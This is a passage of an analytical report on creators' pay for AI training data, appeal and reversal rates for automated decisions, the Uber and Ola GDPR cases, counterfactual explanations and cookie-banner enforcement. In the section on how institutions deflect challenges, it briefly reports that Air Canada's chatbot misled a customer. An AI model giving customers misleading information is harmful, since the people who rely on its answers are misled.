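Who holds the right by default best explains whether creators were asked for permission. HarperCollins needed its authors' permission and sought it, while Taylor & Francis and Wiley went ahead without asking. The default also seems to affect how much creators are paid. The Anthropic settlement is the clearest comparison because the company, the piracy and the sum per book were the same for every author. Trade authors usually get half of that sum, while many textbook authors get much less. However, textbook authors may have had less bargaining power when they signed their contracts, so the comparison does not prove that the default caused the difference.

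Some owners have given up money they could have kept. Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons, owns outright about 400 of the books in the Anthropic settlement. It is passing its share, about $1.2 million, on to the writers, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* and by PC Format in *Dungeons & Dragons stało się tym, czym jest, dzięki ludziom, którzy je stworzyli* (2026). Its customers care about who writes the books, so the company may have valued their goodwill more than the money. But the writers depended on the company's generosity, and owners with less to gain from being generous have little reason to do the same.

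So far, competition between buyers explains less. None of these creators got a higher price by getting AI companies to bid against each other, and HarperCollins's authors could only accept or refuse the price its buyer offered. Swift's contract shows that competition for a star can help, but it concerned Spotify stock, not AI training.

Unions can get creators a share of the money from a right they don't hold, as at Le Monde. A union alone may not be enough, because The Wall Street Journal's reporters have one too, while Le Monde's journalists also had a law that entitled them to a share. In the Anthropic case, authors' associations that aren't unions had a similar effect. The Guild helped shape the 50% default, and the textbook authors' group made Sage correct its email.

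These comparisons cover few cases, and many of the contracts are secret. Taylor & Francis and Wiley have not published a price per book, so their authors cannot easily check whether they received what they were owed. The labels may have promised different terms to famous and unknown artists. Publishers may already be adding AI clauses to new contracts, which would change the default for future books.

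The largest gap concerns advances. HarperCollins could not reduce the advance on a book it had published years earlier, but it can offer the author less for the next one. No public data show whether it has done so.

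## Whether contesting an automated decision changes it

A right to contest an automated decision applies after software has, for example, closed someone's account or cut their shifts, whereas consent, opt-outs and licences apply before anyone uses a person's data or work. How much the right helps people as a group depends on the appeal rate, which is the share of adverse decisions that people challenge, and the reversal rate, which is the share of those challenges that succeed. If people appeal 10% of adverse decisions and win 80% of those appeals, appeals overturn 8% of adverse decisions.

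A high reversal rate means appealing is worthwhile. It also suggests that some of the decisions nobody appealed were wrong, because the same system made them.

### Health insurance denials

Some of the best figures come from American health insurers, which often require prior authorisation, meaning that they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover more than half of the people in the federal programme for older and disabled Americans. In 2024 they denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, according to an analysis of their records by KFF, a health policy research organisation (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

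Of every 1,000 denials, people appealed 115 and got 93 changed. The other 885 stood without review, and nobody knows how many of them were wrong. People probably appeal the clearest mistakes, so the 80.7% rate is unlikely to apply to the rest. But if even 11% of the unappealed denials would have been changed on appeal, insurers left more mistakes in place than they corrected.

KFF points out that some reversals may reflect missing paperwork that a doctor later supplied rather than a bad decision. Either way, contesting denials led insurers to change about 380,000 of them in 2024 that would otherwise have left patients to pay for the treatment themselves or go without.

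KFF has since published figures for 2025 in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans that individuals buy on the federal Marketplace. The 67% leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so it does not necessarily mean that appeals have become harder to win. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so the share of all denials that they reversed on appeal is unknown.

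People appeal even less often when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment they have already had. Marketplace insurers denied about 85 million such claims from in-network doctors and hospitals in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Patients appealed about 0.3% of these denials, and insurers upheld roughly two-thirds of those they reconsidered, so appeals changed about one denial in 900. Many of the denials concerned administrative errors or services the plan did not cover, so the share of wrong decisions may also have been lower.

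None of these figures separates decisions made by AI from those made by people. Insurers use AI to review requests, and a bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many they approve or deny with it. Without such reports, the data show how appeals work in a large bureaucracy, but not whether they work better or worse against AI decisions.

### Removed posts and suspended accounts

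The role of AI is clearer on social media. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can complain to a platform for free when it removes a post, suspends an account or leaves up something they reported. In the Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Some of these reversals might have happened without the Act, despite what the title implies, because Facebook and YouTube already let users appeal before it applied.

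TikTok removed about 112 million uploads in the second half of 2025, and Social Media Today reports that its automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard's blog analysis of the platforms' own reports, states that TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints in the same six months and reversed itself on 46.2% of them. Users therefore challenged roughly 14% of removals, though this is only an approximation because some complaints concerned accounts or posts that TikTok had left up.

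| Adverse decisions | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Changed, as a share of all | Did AI decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | Not recorded |
| Marketplace claims, 2024 | 0.3% | About 35% | 0.1% | Not recorded |
| TikTok removals in the EU, late 2025 | About 14% | 46.2% | About 6% | Automated in 93.8% of cases |

Reversal rates vary widely between companies. Maynard puts the average at 39.1% across the large platforms that disclosed outcomes. YouTube reversed only 9.6% of the decisions that users challenged, while the online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5%. The reversal rate alone doesn't show whether YouTube makes fewer mistakes or its reviewers are more reluctant to admit them.

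### Who reviews the appeal

In all these examples, the first appeal goes to the organisation that made the decision. The Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise how complaints are reviewed, so that software alone does not decide them. TikTok had about 3,700 moderators for the EU in late 2025, judging by staffing figures in Social Media Today. If they had decided every complaint themselves, each would have handled more than 30 per working day on top of their other duties.

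An outside reviewer may also make the first review more careful. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent body. Medicaid and Marketplace plans have no automatic outside medical review. A federal health inspector has suggested that this difference may help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers reverse more denials, but the plans cover different patients and treatments, so the comparison is inconclusive. Automatic review does help people who don't know their rights. In a KFF survey, only 34% of Marketplace enrollees knew they could appeal to an outside reviewer.

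Social media users who want an outside review of a platform's decision have to find the reviewer themselves. Maynard counts 14,989 disputes that users took to out-of-court bodies in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided internally. The platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision.

Many of those defeats probably happened without anyone reviewing the post. The *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, covers about 10,300 decisions made between April 2025 and March 2026. In 7,378 of them, the platform had not supplied the disputed material, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Where the centre could examine the material, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. People whose accounts had been suspended did worst. They submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but platforms supplied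 enough material for the centre to review fewer than 150.

These rulings do not bind the platforms. User Rights, another out-of-court body, tracks what platforms do afterwards. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, which some User Rights staff wrote with Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that TikTok handled the content as User Rights thought it should in almost 90% of cases, and Meta in only about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted from TikTok 69% of the time and from Meta less than 7% of the time. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a "handful of cases" in which platforms had carried out its rulings to remove harmful content.

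Users of TikTok and Facebook have the same right, so the difference depends largely on how far each company chooses to cooperate. The European Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta's own procedure for challenging moderation decisions breaches the Act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

### SCHUFA and the nominal human reviewer

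Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person can contest a decision only if it rests "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this rule in a case against SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and the lender had made the decision.

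The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise both companies could have escaped Article 22, the lender by pointing to the employee who signed the refusal and SCHUFA by pointing to the lender. The lender also could not have explained a score that SCHUFA had calculated.

The same reasoning could apply to a firm that scores job applicants for employers. But the score may fall outside the rule if the lender's staff give real weight to other evidence. Correcting a score also does not oblige the lender to grant the loan.

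Under official EU guidance, an employer or platform cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The decision still counts in law as "solely" automated unless the reviewer has the authority and competence to change it and considers all the relevant data.

Proving that a review was a rubber stamp is much harder. If a manager confirms 200 account closures in a morning, each driver sees only his own letter, which says that a person reviewed his case. To prove that the review was a rubber stamp, he would need to know how long the manager spent on it, what she looked at and how often she overrules the software. The platform holds that information. Even if the manager agreed with the software 99% of the time, that would not be proof, since the software might usually be right.

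The driver's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" is tied to Article 22 as well. If he cannot prove that the human review was nominal, he may also lose access to information that could have helped him prove it. Courts can examine whether the review was more than a signature, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in 2023 when drivers challenged Uber's closure of their accounts, but only if someone brings a case.

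### What 168 legal cases show about evidence

According to *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), the driver's difficulty is common. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, in areas such as hiring, credit, welfare and criminal justice, and recorded whether the challengers had obtained evidence about the system. Challengers with at least partial access won 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those with none won 1 of 11. The other 48 cases were still in progress.

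In one successful case, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission compared how software used by iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, had treated different applicants and found that it was rejecting older people. The company settled for $365,000. The only challenge that succeeded without evidence was in California in 2021, where the state reversed mass lockouts from its benefits system after a public outcry.

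Stewart warns that these figures do not show that evidence caused the victories. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, so many people without evidence never reach court. People who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their claims before anyone records a defeat. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure in strong cases, which would probably have won anyway.

His method of gathering cases adds to the problem. He searched regulators' published enforcement actions and included formal findings, consent decrees and settlements above $50,000, nearly all of which count as wins by definition. Regulators can often demand evidence, so this method filled the sample with cases that had access and succeeded. Among challengers with a private lawyer or none, the gap was smaller but still large, with 17 of 23 winning with access and one of nine winning without it.

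Stewart also did all the coding himself. He recoded 50 cases after two weeks and reached the same judgement about access in 47, which shows he was consistent but not that another coder would have agreed. In borderline cases, he recorded "partial access" if the challengers made a specific, testable claim about the system, and "none" if their claims were general. A specific claim is more likely to succeed whether or not the challenger has seen any evidence, so this measure partly reflects the strength of the case. More than half of the 109 cases were coded as partial access.

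Stewart divides failed challenges into five types:

1. Opacity: the person does not know why the system decided against her.
2. Explanation without evidence: she knows the reason but cannot check it.
3. Evidence without a forum: she can show a mistake, but nobody will hear her appeal.
4. A forum without standards: reviewers hear the appeal but can decide it however they like.
5. Standards without remedies: she wins and nothing changes, as when Meta ignores an out-of-court ruling.

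Stewart argues that laws concentrate on the first type. To remedy the second, he proposes letting people test the system by changing details of their own applications. In his invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, and the employer has to explain why. She would have this evidence without filing a lawsuit, though Stewart accepts that many people would need professional help to use the tool.

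### How institutions deflect challenges

Organisations can resist a challenge in many ways before it is decided. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 public disputes and grouped organisations' responses into six tactics: denying responsibility, denying harm, restricting who can complain, defending the system, keeping it secret, and conceding slowly or only in part.

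Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, denied responsibility by arguing that its customers made the hiring decisions, much as SCHUFA had said of lenders. A US court rejected the argument. After Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, the airline told him that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Organisations can also blame a person to protect the software. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to accuse a pregnant woman of a crime, the police chief blamed "poor investigative work". When UnitedHealth faced a lawsuit over AI and denied care, it said its tool only advised human decision-makers. Having a human in the process can therefore protect the system from criticism as well as from Article 22.

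The longest delays came in Idaho, where a formula set budgets for people receiving care through Medicaid. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued that the state had given them no fair chance to contest cuts to their budgets, and in 2017 they won a commitment to replace the system. By 2026, fourteen years into the dispute, Idaho had still not fully met that commitment. In a similar case in Arkansas, officials adjusted individual plaintiffs' care but resisted an audit of the algorithm, so people who had not sued remained exposed to the same mistakes.

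Other disputes ended within a year. In 2020 the UK government replaced exam grades set by an algorithm with teachers' assessments. The students had little individual bargaining power, but the harm was obvious, the government was clearly responsible and an alternative was ready. Pi and colleagues found similar conditions in other quick victories. Public pressure achieved less where an institution had more to lose by giving way, as when Google employees protested against a contract that the company could not easily leave.

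The researchers found their cases through news reports, academic studies and a database of AI incidents. These sources over-represent disputes that attracted attention and would miss, for example, a worker who complains to a manager and gives up after a week. The sample therefore cannot show how often ordinary challenges succeed.

### The cost of appealing against an employer or platform

Patients appeal few denials even though an insurer cannot drop them for appealing. The effort involved and ignorance of their rights must explain much of this. Workers have another reason not to appeal, because they may still depend on the organisation they would be accusing of a mistake. None of these studies measures how often employers retaliate, but even a small risk can outweigh the benefit of an appeal.

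The warehouse worker from the earlier example might lose shifts worth €80 because the software wrongly marked her as slow. If she has a 60% chance of winning, an appeal is worth €48 to her. Preparing it takes time she values at €20, which leaves an expected gain of €28. But if the employer responded by ending her contract, she would earn €300 a month less in her next-best job, or €3,000 less over ten months. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of €30, so she is better off accepting the mistake.

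The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. Maynard counts about 1.5 million such suspensions at YouTube in the second half of 2025, more than twice the number of decisions YouTube reversed on appeal. Many may have been justified responses to spam, but YouTube itself judges which complaints are unfounded.

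Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and a user who sells goods through a suspended account may earn nothing from it in that time.

The EU's Platform Work Directive forbids platforms to dismiss workers for using their rights under it. If a worker presents facts that suggest this happened, the platform must prove it had another reason. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The rules will be harder to apply if an app offers a driver fewer good jobs after he complains, because he cannot see which jobs he would otherwise have received.

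A driver already dismissed by the app has less to lose by suing, so court cases are likely to over-represent people who have lost their accounts. They are also likely to miss many of the smaller deductions and lost shifts that others tolerate to keep their accounts.

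## Whether explanations give people leverage

A worker can use an explanation to challenge a decision that went against her or to get a better result next time. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola were among the first to try. They used the GDPR to find out how software set their pay, assigned them jobs and closed their accounts.

### What the drivers asked for

The campaign grew out of a 2016 lawsuit in which James Farrar, a driver in the UK, sued Uber for treating him as self-employed. Uber argued that he behaved like a small businessman, citing its own records that he had worked 91 hours in one week and refused 60% of the rides it sent him without being disciplined. Farrar then found the document Uber had given him when he joined, which gave an expected rate of 1.4 to 1.5 trips an hour, far below his own. According to Dubal's *Data Laws at Work*, he concluded that he needed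 control of his own data to prove he was an employee. His organisation, Worker Info Exchange, now helps other drivers get their data.

In June 2020, Worker Info Exchange and a British union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), sent requests to Ola on behalf of three drivers it had dismissed. They asked for each driver's "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", and for the logic Ola used to allocate jobs. Eight Uber drivers asked how the company matched them with passengers and set the price of each trip. In a third case, four Uber drivers challenged the closure of their accounts for alleged fraud.

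The Amsterdam District Court ruled on all three cases in March 2021. It ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had recognised such a right, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021). Uber did better because the court accepted that the company's staff had played a real part in closing the accounts.

### The appeal rulings of April 2023

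On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal sided mostly with the drivers in all three cases. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes how Uber closed four drivers' accounts. Software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two employees then made the final decision. For three of the drivers, Uber could not show what those employees had contributed or that anyone had contacted the drivers first. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account.

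Both companies argued that an explanation would expose trade secrets. Uber added that drivers could use the information to get around its fraud checks. The court ruled that a partial explanation would protect those secrets well enough, so refusing to explain anything was neither necessary nor proportionate. It required the companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons, but did not require them to publish the algorithm.

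The court also ordered Uber to hand over the drivers' data within a month, in a common electronic format. Uber had sent PDFs, which the court did not accept as machine-readable, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The format matters because it is very hard to compare thousands of trips across hundreds of PDFs.

The drivers lost on one important point when the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, although the Austrian data protection authority had read the same words more broadly in 2020 (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, "Explain it to me one more time").

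### What Uber and Ola disclosed

Ola answered that it allocated jobs using data "such as" a driver's cancellation and acceptance history, distance from the passenger, fraud score, type of fuel and contacts with customer care. One advocate described the data that came with this answer as "horse shit". Dubal points out that a driver cannot tell from the list how much each factor counts, what else Ola uses, or what to do to get better jobs.

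Uber disclosed even less. Six months after the appeal ruling, the District Court found that the company had still not explained the dismissals of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU. Uber had sent more information about the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, and argued again that the decisions were not automated. The judge suggested that Uber might be withholding information on purpose to avoid revealing how it makes money.

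By then Uber owed the two drivers €584,000, and the sum was growing by €4,000 a day with no upper limit. That is about €1.5 million a year, which a company of Uber's size can easily afford. In January 2025, Dubal reported that Uber had paid the drivers in the case on pay and job allocation a high penalty but had still not given them adequate information.

The two drivers got more from the penalty than they would have from most explanations, but the money compensated them for not getting an explanation. The penalty also suggests that secrecy was worth more than €4,000 a day to Uber, at least for a while. Uber would have had little reason to pay if the information had been of no use to drivers, competitors or critics.

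### Why the rulings changed little

Dubal found that the drivers could not turn their victories into better pay or more secure work. The companies continued to suspend and dismiss drivers in ways that seemed arbitrary to the drivers, and to pay them different amounts for the same work.

She blames two problems she sees with transparency in general. One is that software changes, as Ola's rules on pay and dismissal did in the three years between the drivers' first requests and the appeal judgments. The other is that the systems compare drivers with one another, so an explanation is less useful to each driver as more of them receive it. Suppose ten well-paid airport jobs come up each evening and the app gives them to the drivers waiting closest to the terminal. A driver who learns this can get one of the jobs by arriving early, but if 50 drivers do the same, 40 of them will spend the evening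 waiting and get none.

Dubal treats Uber's defence as evidence for this view. Uber feared that drivers who understood its systems would get around them, which implies that the systems work partly because drivers do not understand them.

Worker Info Exchange did get some drivers' accounts reopened through access requests, although it found the work extremely time-consuming. In 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate a group of drivers within a week because software alone had dismissed them (*Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). That order is weak evidence because it was a default judgment. Uber said it had not known about the case and would contest the result.

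Dubal also thinks the disclosures could help drivers in lawsuits over whether they are employees, because the disclosures show how closely the companies control drivers' work through software. An employee has a right to a minimum wage and holiday pay, which would be worth much more to a driver than an explanation.

A later Dutch ruling limits this hope. The trade union FNV had asked the courts to treat all Uber drivers in the Netherlands as employees, and won in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 27 January 2026, ruling that employee status depends on each driver's circumstances (Dutch News' *Uber drivers may or may not be employees, appeal court rules* (2026)). Eurofound's *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers* explains that Dutch courts must also give full weight to how far a driver acts as an entrepreneur. Proof that an algorithm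 controls a driver's work can therefore help the driver's claim, but it does not decide the claim by itself.

### What drivers learned by pooling their data

A driver who sees only his own trips cannot tell whether a bad month was bad luck or a change in the system. To address this, Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford worked with drivers and union organisers to combine records that 258 UK drivers had obtained from Uber, covering 1.5 million trips. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) compares the periods before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023. Under dynamic pricing, an algorithm varies both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay from trip to trip.

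Uber drivers' average earnings fell from more than £22 an hour to just over £19, or roughly £120 less for a 40-hour week, after adjusting for inflation but before costs such as fuel. Uber's typical share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. Drivers also spent more time waiting for jobs, their pay became harder to predict, and the gap between the best- and worst-paid drivers widened. Uber disputed the figures.

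The study has no comparison group of drivers who stayed on the old system, so other changes, such as more drivers competing for the same passengers, could explain part of the fall in pay. The drivers also volunteered, and those whose pay had dropped may have been keener to take part. Dynamic pay potentially affects 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, according to *Invitation : Online workshop* (2025), a letter from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) to its members, and the sample is about 0.3% of that number. Volunteers' bad luck is less likely to explain the rise in Uber's share, because the company decides how to divide each fare.

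Pooling data overcomes part of Dubal's objection. The researchers could measure the algorithm's effects without anyone explaining it, and could measure them again if Uber changed it. Their most useful result, how each fare is divided, also stays valuable when every driver knows it, because all drivers could bargain over it with Uber. A tip about airport jobs, by contrast, helps one driver at the expense of another.

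So on this test, access to data does better than explanation, at least for groups. But it only helps if drivers can get complete records in a usable format and someone has the skill to analyse them. The limits on access requests in the Digital Omnibus could make those records harder to get.

The study has not raised anyone's pay so far, but drivers are trying to use it. In November 2025 Worker Info Exchange demanded that Uber stop using the pay system. Digital Watch's *Legal action targets Uber AI pay model* reports that the group relied on the Oxford research. The group sued in Amsterdam in September 2026, seeking damages and an order to stop the practice. The claim concerns about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. TaxiPoint lists seven countries involved, including the UK, France and Poland.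 MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that Uber has categorically rejected the allegations.

Access requests had already helped bring about a fine against Uber. The Swiss group PersonalData.io helped French Uber drivers request data about decisions affecting them, and 171 of them complained to the French regulator through a human rights organisation. The case passed to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for using software alone to suspend drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings and, in some cases, to permanently close their accounts over low ratings. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about this.

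Uber has stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. That could protect drivers who never asked for anything, whom the Amsterdam rulings had failed to protect. But Uber has appealed. It denies ever automating permanent account closures and says it closed only 126 accounts in Europe over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The drivers who complained get none of the fine, so PersonalData.io is preparing a separate claim for compensation.

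### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Amsterdam rulings bind only the companies involved, but the EU's Court of Justice has since set a similar standard for all member states. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk in an automated check. She asked the agency how it had reached that result, but it would not fully explain.

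In February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data to reach that result. The agency must explain them concisely and intelligibly. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

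The ruling also weakens the trade-secret defence. Austrian law had generally excluded access wherever it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court did not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that relies on the defence must now show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and may still decide in the company's favour.

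The woman had to pursue the question through a regulator and several courts over a phone contract costing €120 a year. Few people would do that for themselves. Her case is more likely to help people who make similar requests later, because credit agencies now have a clear standard to meet when they respond, although that standard does not oblige any phone company to accept those people as customers.

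### What Article 86 adds, and when

Metikoš warned in 2023 that people would be left without an explanation whenever software had a crucial influence on a decision but a human made it. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act didn't address this problem, but legislators later added Article 86 to cover such cases. The Uber driver who lost because of an interview might now be able to demand an explanation, since the Act's list of high-risk systems includes software that monitors workers or helps decide whether to dismiss them.

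The article gives a driver no right to have the decision reviewed or reversed. It also sets no deadline for the answer, unlike the GDPR's rules on access requests.

Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, even though an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's chapter on high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as employment and credit. Article 86 is in a later chapter on enforcement, so it kept its original start date. However, the postponed chapter contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk. An employer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply, and that nobody can use Article 86 before then.

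Even if that argument fails, the delay makes the right harder to use. The postponed rules include the employer's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, and the supplier's duty to give the employer enough information to interpret the system's output. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation without knowing that such a system was involved, and the employer may not understand the system well enough to explain the decision.

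### Explanations that describe a different result

The Court of Justice suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. This resembles what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have received the loan if your income had been €6,000 higher". A bank can produce such explanations cheaply without revealing how its model works, and most people can understand them.

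Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank gives each applicant one point for every €1,000 of yearly income and two points for every year in her current job. It takes away eight points for each missed payment on her record, and lends to anyone with at least 40. An applicant earns €36,000, has been in her job for three years and has one missed payment on record. She scores 36 + 6 − 8 = 34, so the bank refuses her. All of these explanations are true:

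| "You would have been accepted if..." | Her score would have been | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| you had earned €6,000 more | 40 | Look for better-paid work |
| you had been in your job three years longer | 40 | Wait |
| you had not missed a payment | 42 | Check the record, or let it age |

Suppose the missed payment belongs to a stranger with the same name. The refusal is then a mistake, but she would never discover it from the first two explanations. She might spend a year trying to earn more when a phone call could have got her the loan.

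The bank decides which explanation a person gets. The software that generates explanations usually looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, but someone has to define what counts as small. State and colleagues note that the interests of the organisation and the person may conflict here, and a bank has little reason to choose an explanation that invites a complaint.

### Adapting to a decision and challenging it

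Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which means getting a better decision in future, from contestability, which means having grounds to demand that the organisation revoke its decision. Counterfactual explanations are well suited to recourse. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview can look for another internship. But these explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the calculation, because they take the decision process as given and describe how to meet its requirements.

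Recourse also depends on the rules staying the same. If the bank raises its threshold from 40 points to 45 while the applicant is looking for a better job, she can do what the explanation suggested and be refused again. Uber and Ola drivers faced the same problem when the companies changed their systems.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that even an explanation that makes a decision look suspicious gives someone only weak grounds to challenge it. Suppose a bank's model refused an applicant but would have accepted her if she had earned €10 more a year. She could fairly say that €10 doesn't separate a good borrower from a bad one. But the bank could reply that it should have refused the person earning €10 more as well. The explanation suggests that the model makes a mistake in or near her case, but doesn't show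 that refusing her was the mistake.

They propose three kinds of evidence that would do better, because each shows that the organisation failed to meet its own standards. The simplest is wrong data, such as the stranger's missed payment. Another is relevant evidence that the model did not use, such as savings large enough to repay the whole loan. The last is disagreement between equally good models. If the bank could have chosen any of ten equally accurate models and six would have accepted the applicant, the bank's refusal depended on an arbitrary choice of model.

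Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence. An applicant can make an ordinary access request, compare the answer with her own records to find wrong data, and see whether the lender used data it should not have. Pasquale imagines a lender that judges people by the websites they visit, their groceries, their music playlists and their voting records. A counterfactual based only on income would leave all of this out. But the applicant could not discover the disagreement between models herself, because only the bank or an outside auditor could build and compare them.

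Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of questions to the model. Stewart similarly proposes that people test the system with altered applications. In the example, the applicant could ask what would happen without the missed payment and learn that the bank would accept her. But she would have to suspect that the payment mattered before she could ask about it, and she would still have to prove that it was not hers.

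Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than in court, and think an organisation committed to its own standards should change its decision when shown good evidence. A bank has a commercial reason to do so, since it can earn interest by lending to a reliable borrower it had wrongly refused. A platform with more drivers than it needs loses almost nothing when it dismisses an honest one, and checking his evidence costs money. Even if he can prove that the software mistook his detour for fraud, he may still need a court or regulator to make the platform consider his evidence.

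## Whether regulators make up for weak bargaining power

A driver or loan applicant may have good evidence of a mistake but nothing to offer the company in return for correcting it. A regulator can order the company to change and fine it if it refuses. The most encouraging evidence that this works comes from cookie banners, where a visitor cannot bargain for a button the website has left out.

### Reject buttons, 2018 to 2024

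Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, reconstructed the appearance of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. They replayed saved pages from two public web archives and used software to find each cookie banner and classify its buttons. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the number that let visitors reject cookies as well as accept them rose from 73 (2.94%) in 2018 to 760 (30.66%) in 2024.

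The largest increases came in 2022 and 2024. At the end of 2021, the French data protection authority, CNIL, penalised Google and Meta for banners that put "accept" on the first page but not "reject". Among the French sites, 16% more complied by March 2022 and another 22% by September. Google also redesigned its banner across the EU, so people in countries whose regulators had not acted got a "reject" button too.

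CNIL had published advice on cookies in 2020 and given companies until March 2021 to follow it, but the researchers saw no similar rise after either date. The penalties seem to have persuaded French websites to comply when the advice alone had not. However, the sample includes only 81 French sites, so at most a few dozen account for the rise.

In May 2021 noyb challenged about 500 websites whose cookie banners came from OneTrust, a consent management platform, and contacted the owners before filing formal complaints. By August, before any authority had ruled, 42% of the sites had fixed the problems. This supports the deterrence argument, since the threat of a case was enough to make these sites change.

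Websites also did better in countries with more active regulators, although there are exceptions:

| Country | Cookie cases | Total fines | Sites with a reject option, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15 | None recorded | 60.6% |
| Spain | 74 | €37.0 million | 43.2% |
| Slovakia | None recorded | None recorded | 42.7% |
| France | 43 | €645.3 million | 42.0% |
| Hungary | 3 | €25,000 | 20.4% |
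| Lithuania | None recorded | None recorded | 14.1% |

Across 23 countries, compliance correlated more strongly with published guidance (0.62) than with the number of cases (0.42). Taken separately, guidance accounts statistically for about 38% of the variation in compliance between countries, and the number of cases for about 18%.

These correlations do not show that regulators caused the improvement. A public that cares about privacy might produce both an active regulator and careful websites, which would make regulators look more effective than they are. Spillovers between countries make them look less effective. If Slovak sites improved because of cases in France, the comparison does not count that improvement as an effect of French enforcement.

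The trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. When the researchers checked 500 sites by hand, they found their software had detected only 53.2% of the banners. The tool also misses about a third of banners that lack a reject option. Co-author Vincent Toubiana works for CNIL, the regulator whose case the paper credits with much of the French improvement.

A website can also show a reject button and ignore it, but in Clarke and Mehrnezhad's UK measurements, refusing prevented most tracking, so many visitors are probably better off with the button than they were without it. After six years of the GDPR, however, more than two-thirds of the sites in the main sample still did not offer both accept and reject options.

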